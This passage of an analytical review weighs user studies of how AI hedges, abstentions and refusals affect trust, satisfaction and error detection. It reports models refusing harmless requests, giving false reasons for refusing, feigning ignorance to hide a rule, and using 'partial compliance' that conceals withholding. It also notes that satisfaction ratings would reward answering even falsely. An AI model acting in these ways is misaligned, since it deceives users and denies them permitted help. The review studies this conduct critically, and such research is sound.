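In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about the models' errors that users could not get from the explanations.

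The overestimate may not be as large in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the full range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. Someone used to better performance would overestimate their accuracy here. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and each step up raised participants' estimates that it was right. Longer explanations also raised these estimates. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was, while the long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. The extra words did not help people spot errors. Participants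 rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies, and the analysis favoured no real difference. A long, fluent explanation may therefore weaken the effect of a hedge.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether hedges would help if they matched the model's internal confidence. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings for which the wording already matched, such as "not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently informative, and people who did might learn to give those hedges more weight.

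In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their choices more accurate, even though it improved their judgments. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right for 39% of the same questions.

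The choices available to participants probably explain why hedges improved decisions in the medical experiment but not here. Anyone who rejected a wrong "yes" to a medical question was left with the right answer, and could search the web before deciding. Someone who rejected a wrong answer to a physics question still had three options left and often no idea which to choose. Users who doubt an answer because it is hedged may still need a better source to find the right one.

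### Hedges on the right and the wrong moves

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game to separate the effect of a hedge from whether the hedge came at the right time. In the game, a human helper sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place where. The helper cannot see the AI's board, and a description such as "the pink piece" may fit several pieces. The AI in the recordings, GPT-4.1, often placed the wrong piece and reported the move without expressing doubt.

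The researchers asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to read the recordings from the helper's point of view. For each move, participants estimated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move or intervene. About 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version.

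| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

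People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. An exact description of the piece significantly reduced acceptance of wrong moves, by 21 points, although the AI sounded just as confident. Participants could catch the error themselves by comparing the description with what the helper had asked for.

In the third version, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. People accepted 34% of the hedged moves, compared with 59% of the same moves when they were described without a hedge, a significant difference. Acceptance of right moves also fell slightly, from 79% to 74%, but this could be chance. People who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

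A real system can't identify which of its moves are wrong, so the fourth version based its hedges on the model's probability estimates. The researchers had asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and they added a hedge whenever those probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. This rule put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but Poelitz and colleagues did not test this drop for significance. Acceptance of all right moves, hedged or not, fell by 18 points, which was also not significant.

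If one person judged all 42 of these hedged moves, the hedges would on average stop them from accepting about 4.6 wrong moves and about 4.9 right ones. So if both kinds of mistake matter equally, the hedges did roughly as much harm as good. The evidence is stronger that the model's own hedges were less helpful than the well-placed ones for telling right moves from wrong ones. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with the model's own hedges, a significant difference.

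The fourth version was a particularly hard test because, for the moves in this study, the model's estimate was no better than chance at telling its right moves from its wrong ones, though it was somewhat better than chance across all the recordings. The result shows what happens when hedges carry almost no information. A system with a better estimate should produce results between those of the third and fourth versions. The participants were also judging recordings, so a bad decision had no effect on the game.

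More detailed uncertainty signals do not necessarily solve this problem. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on uncertainty cues at different levels of detail. Cues for individual words or parts of words increased agreement with the AI without making users better at detecting errors. A cue for the whole answer lowered users' confidence in their own final answers. Cues for the relations stated in the answer led users to click fewer links and do fewer searches, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found with first-person hedges. Users may have treated those cues as a substitute for checking.

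### Is a medium hedge better than a strong one?

Moderate hedging seemed to work best in one experiment. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee gave 156 people advice from a language model as they played the word-guessing game Codenames, and varied how uncertain the advice sounded. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

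However, the "medium" advice was plain text. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), players were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had added hedges or boosters (phrases such as "I'm sure that"). On this reading, the experiment shows that people did better without any comment on certainty, but not whether a mild hedge is better than a strong one. Players might also have found a phrase attached to every piece of advice tiresome, and it would not have helped them tell good advice from bad.

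In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, trust rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", with no sign of a peak in the middle. The games in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) showed a similar pattern. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's".

A medium hedge could still lead to better decisions, even if users trust it less than a confident answer. A strong hedge that reduces reliance to 4% has almost the same effect as an abstention, because nearly everyone ignores the answer. The table shows how often a user would end up with the right answer, assuming they would be right 40% of the time alone and rely on the AI at the rates above whether or not its answer is right.

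| Opening words | If the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right | If it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 41% | 39% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 54% | 26% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 58% | 22% |

Users gain most from relying on the AI's answer as much as possible when it is better than their own, and from ignoring it when it is worse. A medium hedge would therefore be the best wording only if it changed how people used the answer, for instance by leading them to check it when they would otherwise have accepted or rejected it outright. That is plausible, but Xu and colleagues' result does not establish it. The evidence better supports making the hedge stronger when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

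### This answer or the whole system?

Users mostly take a hedge to be about the particular answer, but a first-person hedge also seems to lower their opinion of the system somewhat. Kim and colleagues asked participants when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble with that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Another ten said the question itself was hard. A few suspected that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful.

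The wording of the hedge affected these explanations. Of the 92 people who saw first-person hedges, 19 (about 21%) blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7 of the 94 (about 7%) who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often mentioned hard questions or conflicting and unreliable information (51.5%, compared with 41.3%). This fits Gaertig and Simmons's results with human advisers, who lost credit for saying they were "not sure" but not for calling the event uncertain.

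Participants' behaviour also suggests that hearing "I'm not sure" about some answers made people more suspicious of the rest. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group gave the correct answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% among people who never saw a hedge. The last two figures are almost the same, as would be expected if people took an impersonal hedge to concern only the answer it accompanied. Greater suspicion would also explain why the first-person group was less willing to use the system. But the figures come from exploratory analyses, and Kim and colleagues did not test this particular difference.

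The hedges also made people more careful with unhedged answers, which helps to resolve a disagreement about what the experiment found. In the first-person group, participants were right 75.7% of the time when the answer was hedged and 73.6% when it was not, both well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that hedges reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true within the first-person group, where the difference between hedged and unhedged answers was not significant, but this comparison misses most of the benefit because accuracy was higher on both.

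These distinctions may depend on language and culture. All three main experiments recruited English speakers in the United States or the United Kingdom, and Kim and colleagues warn that people in other cultures may interpret uncertainty differently. The contrast between "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" might be less noticeable, for example, in a language that often omits subject pronouns.

An attentive user could draw the opposite conclusion and trust the unhedged answers more, as can happen when a system sometimes abstains. The experiments show only faint signs of this. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, while people who saw no hedges agreed with 80.9%. In the puzzle study, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model's own estimate failed to flag, up from 56% without any hedging. Neither difference is firm evidence, but the second would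 be dangerous if it held up, because users would be most confident about the errors that the system failed to notice.

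## Do users prefer a wrong answer to no answer?

An abstention gives the user no answer, unlike a hedge. Nahar and colleagues compared abstentions with correct answers and hallucinations, and found that people were more satisfied even with hallucinations than with abstentions. The participants weren't told which answers were false, so this doesn't mean that people want false answers.

### Correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions

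Nahar and colleagues took 36 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark with many questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?" They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a correct answer and a hallucination for each question, each two short sentences long. For the question of whether American lawyers may lie for their clients, the correct answer was that they may not, and the hallucination was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

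The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. In one group, the system answered all 18 questions, giving nine correct answers and nine hallucinations. In two groups it abstained twice and gave eight of each, and in the other two it abstained four times and gave seven of each. The system either gave no reason for abstaining ("I am unable to answer that question") or said it had found too little or conflicting information. The researchers rotated the replies across the questions so that the questions it abstained on were no harder than those it answered.

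The table shows average satisfaction on the scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the average over all 18 replies.

| How often the system abstained | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Abstentions | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a | 3.38 |
| Twice, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four times, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
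| Four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

Correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions received significantly different scores in all four groups that saw abstentions. In the group with two bare abstentions, a correct answer scored 0.77 points more than a hallucination, and an abstention scored 1.76 points less than a hallucination. To maximize satisfaction alone, a system should therefore answer every question, even when its answer is certain to be false. This would matter a great deal if developers used such ratings in training.

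Participants could tell correct answers from hallucinations to some extent. They rated correct answers 3.86 to 3.98 for accuracy, depending on the group, and hallucinations 3.05 to 3.16.

### Did participants know that the answers were wrong?

An accuracy rating of about 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so participants on average found the hallucinations doubtful rather than false. Someone who thinks an answer has a fair chance of being right has good reason to prefer it to nothing, especially if they can check it. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people value a definite answer. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the averages whether people would still prefer an answer they were sure was false.

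The researchers give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The user might suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to a reply that the system isn't confident enough to answer. But participants in the experiment never faced this choice, because they saw only one reply to each question.

The wording of the satisfaction question also put abstentions at a disadvantage. It asked about "the AI's answer", and some participants may have chosen the lowest rating simply because the reply contained no answer. Ratings for rare bare abstentions averaged 1.23, so at least three quarters of them must have been 1.

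The result was much less clear when Nahar and colleagues asked about the preference directly. After the session, participants rated their agreement with "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all", and the average was 3.03, almost exactly neutral. Perhaps they were thinking of more serious questions than whether to wash a chicken, or they care less about avoiding false answers in practice than they say they do.

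Preferring any answer to none can hurt users when the answer is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were correct about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident.

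### When does a reason help?

When the system abstained twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The first increase was significantly larger than the second, so reasons seem to have helped more when the system abstained less often.

It is not clear why. Nahar and colleagues considered whether a reason made the system seem more confident, but found no significant effect. Another possibility is that the reasons started to sound like stock excuses, because people who saw four abstentions with reasons read each of the two reasons twice, word for word. An experiment that varied the wording but not the number of abstentions could test this.

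Reasons also improved people's general attitude to abstentions, and here there was no sign that the benefit depended on frequency. Participants who had seen reasons agreed less with six negative statements, such as "I see it as a sign of failure when AI systems refuse to answer", than those who had seen bare abstentions. The average difference was 0.33 points.

However, even the highest-rated abstentions, which were rare and came with a reason, scored more than a point below hallucinations. They also slightly lowered average satisfaction across the session's 18 replies, which was 3.21 with these abstentions and 3.38 without any, a difference that was only just significant.

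### Why users gave no credit for selectivity

Participants did not seem to take abstentions as a sign that a system's other answers were more reliable. They rated the answers of abstaining systems as no more accurate than those of the system that never abstained. They also saw no difference in how confident the systems were when they answered, but they thought a system was about 46 points less confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when it abstained than when it answered.

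But participants were right to give these systems no credit, because the systems weren't selective. The researchers had made room for the abstentions by removing equal numbers of correct answers and hallucinations. Half of the remaining answers were correct in every group, so abstaining didn't improve accuracy on the questions the systems answered. The result suggests that people don't simply assume an abstaining system is selective, but the study didn't test whether they would notice one that was.

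The random order of the replies also weakened the test, because participants could draw conclusions from an abstention only after seeing one. On average, a third of the answers came before the first abstention when there were two abstentions, and a fifth when there were four. The ratings of these early answers could not reflect any credit for abstaining, so including them made any effect look smaller.

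People may not give an AI credit for abstaining even if they know that it is supposed to be selective. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised one group every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise them only when its advice was likely to help. It then abstained on two decisions, with the message "No advice available."

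Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Average confidence in this advice was 68 out of 100 in the group with the selective AI and 71 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The selective AI's abstentions were random here too. Wolczynski and colleagues had told participants that the AI was selective, but participants never learned whether the advice was right, so they couldn't see whether being selective made it any better.

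### Is the system's rating unaffected?

Participants disliked the individual abstentions but did not clearly think less of the system. Their overall evaluation of it did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the four abstaining systems (95% confidence interval: −0.10 to 0.28).

This null result could mean that participants were indifferent, or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference. Nahar and colleagues chose their sample size to have a 95% chance of detecting what statisticians call a small effect on the ratings of replies, which each participant gave 18 times. Each participant gave an overall evaluation of the system only once. By a standard power calculation, the chance of detecting an effect of the same size on that evaluation across the five groups was a little under 50%.

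The direct comparison between abstaining and never abstaining was more sensitive, with about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.27 points. Abstaining is therefore unlikely to cause a large drop in the overall evaluation, but it could cause a modest one.

The overall evaluation seems to have fallen less than satisfaction did. Across the four abstaining groups, average satisfaction with all 18 replies was about 0.32 points lower than in the group without abstentions. That is slightly more than the largest drop in the confidence interval for the overall evaluation. The comparison is rough because a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on the other.

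Several features of the experiment could explain the gap. Abstentions made up at most 22% of the replies, and participants may have judged the system mainly on the rest. Some of the qualities they rated, such as "friendly" and "pleasant", have little to do with how many questions a system answers. Each participant also saw only one system, so someone who saw four abstentions couldn't compare that system with one that always answered. In everyday use, people can ask another chatbot the same question.

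### People who dislike uncertainty

People's evaluations also differ in ways the average doesn't show. At the start of their study, Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. They asked participants how well six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," described them.

The table compares people with a low, average and high need for closure, where low and high mean one standard deviation below and above the average. The figures are estimates from statistical models fitted to the whole sample.

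| | Low need | Average need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall evaluation of the system that never abstained | 3.06 | 3.35 | 3.64 |
| Overall evaluation of the abstaining systems | 3.30 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| How much more satisfying answers were than abstentions | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| How much more accurate correct answers seemed than hallucinations | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

People with a high need for closure rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the abstaining systems, a significant difference. People with a low need for closure rated it 0.24 points lower, though this could be chance. These differences partly cancel out in the average, so at least some participants cared whether the system abstained.

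In Nahar and colleagues' study, people with a high need for closure rated the abstaining systems about the same as everyone else did, but they liked the system that never abstained much more than others did. They seem to have rewarded constant answering more than they punished abstaining. The paper describes them as evaluating abstaining systems more negatively, which is true in comparison with their ratings of the system that always answered.

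People with a higher need for closure weren't noticeably more dissatisfied with individual abstentions either. The gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was almost the same at every level of need for closure. But most ratings of abstentions were already at the bottom of the scale, which left little room to show stronger dislike.

The last row of the table is more worrying because people with a high need for closure saw less difference in accuracy between correct answers and hallucinations. The users who most appreciate a system that always answers may therefore be worse at noticing when it is wrong. A company that made its system abstain less to please these users would give them more hallucinations, which they may be less likely to notice.

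Giving reasons for abstaining could be a better way to accommodate these users. Among people with a high need for closure, reasons reduced negative attitudes to abstentions by 0.53 points. Among those with a low need, the reduction was only 0.14 points and could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues found an even clearer case of opposite reactions hidden by an average. They measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions and compared the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest with the other 340.

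| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| All participants | about 64% | about 64% |

The decrease among the less confident people could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions to the abstentions was significant. A company that looked only at the overall rate would conclude that abstaining made no difference.

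Confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that people who trust their own judgment get tired of weighing advice against it and eventually stop listening. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. They also measured effort after the decisions, so they can't be sure that effort influenced the decisions.

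### Abstaining when the question is unclear

Perceived competence also held up in an earlier experiment with a simpler system. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from software. Twenty of the phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", which 63% of people in a preliminary test had been unsure about.

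The software's suggestions were always right for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong ones and a third group none. The researchers had told the third group that the software could not reach a decision on some phrases. The analysis covered 108 participants, and ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| On ambiguous phrases, the software | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Perceived performance | Perceived competence | Perceived trustworthiness |
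|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct suggestions | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstained | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Gave wrong suggestions | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of the differences in perceived performance, competence or trustworthiness was significant, but with only about 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a half-point difference.

Participants also gave nearly the same ratings to software that was wrong on a third of the phrases and software that was always right. They had no feedback, and the errors were all on phrases where they couldn't be sure of the answer themselves. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that abstaining did not hurt the software's reputation, but wrong suggestions did not hurt it either. If participants had discovered the errors, abstaining might have looked much better by comparison.

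The effect on accuracy was much clearer. Wrong suggestions lowered it by 27 percentage points compared with abstentions, while correct suggestions raised it by only 7, which could be chance. If both figures are right, abstaining is better for the user whenever a suggestion has more than about a 21% chance of being wrong. Many participants were unaware of the influence, and 56% of those given wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected their decisions.

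Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, also found that abstaining helped. They showed people wildlife camera photographs on which an AI was uncertain and asked whether there was an animal in them. People did better when they learned that the AI had left the decision to them but did not see its prediction.

In medicine, where mistakes matter more, wrong predictions again did more harm than abstentions, but abstentions also caused problems. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. When the AI abstained on one of the conditions, the clinicians saw the message "the model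 defers to you".

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them took an abstention as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. An abstention can therefore mislead users about the answer, even if it doesn't change their opinion of the system.

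### How far do the results apply?

The two main experiments used different kinds of questions. One included questions such as what happens if you swallow gum, which people would expect an AI to be able to answer, so an abstention looks like ignorance of something others know. The other used ambiguous phrases, which give the user an obvious reason for the abstention. In the signalling example with human advisers, "I don't know" made an adviser look incompetent if the listener knew the answer could be found, but was uninformative if the listener knew it couldn't. Nahar and colleagues' experiment excluded obscure topics, so the low satisfaction it found might not extend to questions that are visibly hard or unanswerable.

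The participants also received prepared replies and couldn't respond to them. A real user could rephrase the question, ask what information is missing or look elsewhere. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an AI system for policy and development research that explains why it can't answer and suggests what to try instead. Some users took its abstentions as a sign of honesty or an invitation to rephrase the question, while others saw them as a limitation. Users may be more satisfied with an abstention that leads to a better question than with one that ends the exchange.

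Low stakes probably also made hallucinations more acceptable. Nahar and colleagues' participants had not chosen the questions, did not need the answers and lost nothing by accepting a false one. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made people follow the AI less and say "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without access to AI. Higher stakes might make users more tolerant of an AI that abstains, but users who urgently need an answer could be less satisfied.

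Nahar and colleagues tested abstention rates of 11% and 22%, basing the higher rate on a benchmark in which one model declined 23.4% of harmless requests. But Gemini 4 Carbon's results on the hard questions of *AA-Omniscience* imply that it abstained on about 36% of them. The experiment didn't test how users would react to that rate, or to an abstention every day for a month. The software in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment abstained on a third of the phrases without a detectable loss of credibility, but those users knew in advance that it would abstain, and they could see why it did.

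Perhaps the most important limit is that participants rated every reply without knowing whether it was true, because Nahar and colleagues told them about the hallucinations only afterwards. In Sah and colleagues' experiments with human advisers, people who got feedback rated a wrong adviser lower if the adviser had been confident. Similarly, a hallucination that first scored 3 out of 5 might score lower than an abstention once the user discovers the error. Many chatbot users also rate answers before they have had a chance to find out whether they are right.

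## Does the reason or wording of an abstention change how users judge it?

Nahar and colleagues tested only abstentions that were supposed to come from missing knowledge. A policy refusal ("I will not") also leaves the user without an answer, but the user learns about the system's rules or values rather than its ability, as they would from "I cannot".

In theory, a policy refusal should harm perceived competence less than "I don't know" does. In the signalling example with human advisers, an honest "I don't know" lowered the chance that the adviser was competent from 50% to 34%, because weak advisers said it more often. If strong and weak systems are equally likely to refuse to give out Maria Keller's private number, a refusal leaves the user's estimate at 50%. The user may still think the rule is silly. If the question was plainly innocent, they may also decide that the system wasn't capable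 of recognising this, and lower their estimate of its competence.

AI systems often say "can't" both when they don't know an answer and when a rule stops them from giving it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied policy refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*, and one of their examples, "I can't answer that", is almost the same as Nahar and colleagues' bare knowledge abstention. Someone who reads either sentence can only infer the reason from the question they asked. They would probably suspect ignorance if they had asked about swallowing gum and a rule if they had asked for a private number, but either could explain an abstention on a question about drug doses.

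### When the stated reason is not the real one

The reason a model gives for abstaining doesn't always explain the abstention. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly asked several models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 topics. GPT-4.1 declined about 3.9% of the time, and in 69.8% of those cases it cited the length of the text. It gave this reason for not repeating an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. When the researchers shortened the articles that GPT-4.1 had called too long, it sometimes repeated them and sometimes cited length again.

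GPT-5 more often objected that it couldn't verify recent claims about real people, although it repeated many other pages containing such claims. The objection is also odd because repeating a text doesn't require verifying it.

An inconsistent reason doesn't prove a hidden rule, because models vary between attempts. In 173 cases, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated an article and sometimes declined to repeat the same one. Dai and colleagues treat the reasons as learned phrases that may not describe what caused the refusal. A wrong reason can still mislead users about what to do next. For example, a user who believes their text was too long will shorten it, perhaps unnecessarily.

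In other cases, a claim of ignorance seems to hide a rule against answering. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a paper on controlling how models handle sensitive topics, has a category for "feigned ignorance", in which a model pretends not to know well-established facts. In one example, a model asked to explain evolution claims to be "drawing a blank". *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes a long conversation in which one model declined to judge its own provider, saying it had no access to internal documents, but freely judged other companies. When the user pressed the point, the model agreed that this was inconsistent. Chatbots often concede what a user insists on, so the admission is weak evidence of a hidden rule. The difference in treatment is better evidence, but it comes from one conversation.

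None of these papers measured how users react when they discover that a system has given a false reason. At the least, refusals disguised as ignorance make a genuine "I don't know" less useful, because users can no longer infer that the answer is hard to find. A company that cares about its reputation would also be tempted to disguise ignorance as policy if citing a rule makes its system look more capable than admitting ignorance does.

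### Why a bare denial frustrates

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on technical limitations and the other on policy restrictions. The baseline was a brief denial without a reason. Factual denials included an explanation, diverting denials directed the user to something else, and opinionated denials included a judgment of the request.

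Participants found the baseline, a bare denial, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which offered an alternative. They probably reacted this way because users can't tell from a bare denial whether to rephrase the question, add detail, look elsewhere or drop the matter. A reason helps them choose, and an alternative saves them part of the work.

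Nahar and colleagues' results for knowledge abstentions partly agree, since giving a reason raised satisfaction when abstentions were rare. The finding that users react worst to bare denials is therefore one of the few about wording that has support from outside studies of policy refusals. However, a technical limitation isn't always missing knowledge, because a system may also lack a tool or a skill.

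It is harder to say whether "cannot" makes a system look less able than "will not." A direct test would give everyone the same question and vary only whether the system lacked the information or was not allowed to share it. But Wester and colleagues examined these two limits in separate studies, and Zheng and colleagues tested only policy refusals and did not ask participants how competent the chatbot seemed.

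### Innocent and harmful motives

Zheng and colleagues' experiment is the most detailed on wording. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight questions to put to chatbots. The questions looked harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?", but participants had to imagine a motive for asking each one. For the vaccine question, they imagined being either a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely called vaccines dangerous.

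Each participant got a full answer to four questions. The other four replies held something back, each in a different way:

- A direct refusal declined without elaborating.
- An explained refusal declined and said why.
- A redirection declined but offered related information.
- "Partial compliance" gave a deliberately vague answer and never mentioned that it was withholding anything.

Half of the participants saw the chatbots abstain when the motive was harmful, and the other half saw them abstain when it was innocent. The table shows average ratings on 1-to-7 scales, calculated from the paper's regression results.

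| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

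In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points over refusing directly, even though half of the replies held something back. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, reasons no longer helped noticeably once 22% of the replies were abstentions. Those reasons may have lost their effect through repetition, whereas each of Zheng and colleagues' participants read only one explained refusal, written for the question asked. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this.

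Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, and the motive for only 0.04%. They conclude that motives hardly matter. However, the motive shifted ratings of full answers and refusals in opposite directions, so its effects partly cancelled out in the 0.04% figure, which averages over both.

| Reply | Satisfaction, innocent motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Appropriateness, innocent motive | Appropriateness, harmful motive |
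|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

People who imagined a harmful motive rated a direct refusal about one point more appropriate than people who imagined an innocent one, and they were less dissatisfied with it. The paper reports the opposite, that people who imagined a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals, based on a regression with separate terms for the reply, the motive and whether the two matched. But in this experiment the reply and the motive together determine whether they match, so only the sums of these terms can be interpreted. The table gives those sums, which also reproduce the paper's overall averages.

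The main conclusion still holds, because the kind of reply mattered much more than the motive. Even when the participant's motive justified a direct refusal, the refusal scored lower than a vague answer to an innocent question.

These results may not extend to requests that look dangerous. A refusal to explain how vaccines work is baffling whatever the user's motive, since the chatbot could not have known that motive. The participants were also only role-playing, and people who really wanted to deceive the public might be less understanding of a refusal.

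### The vague answer that users liked best

Users liked partial compliance far more than any other way of holding back. It lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points compared with a full answer, while a direct refusal lowered it by 3.45. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to stay safe without annoying users.

But users may have liked the vague answer because they didn't notice that the chatbot was withholding anything. They rated it only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a direct refusal. They also rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, even though the vague answer was designed to hide that the chatbot was declining. People can't judge how open a reply is if they don't know what it leaves out, so these transparency ratings mean little.

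Dai and colleagues are much more critical of replies that only seem to cooperate, which they call deceptive. In one of their examples, DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead produced a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". This is worse than a vague reply, but in both cases the user may not realise that they did not get what they asked for.

The finding applies poorly to knowledge abstentions. A vague answer may at least prevent harm when a rule forbids details, but when the system doesn't have the details, a vague answer hides that from someone who may need to look elsewhere. Users might well prefer it to "I don't know", just as they preferred hallucinations in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but that preference wouldn't show that vague answers help them.

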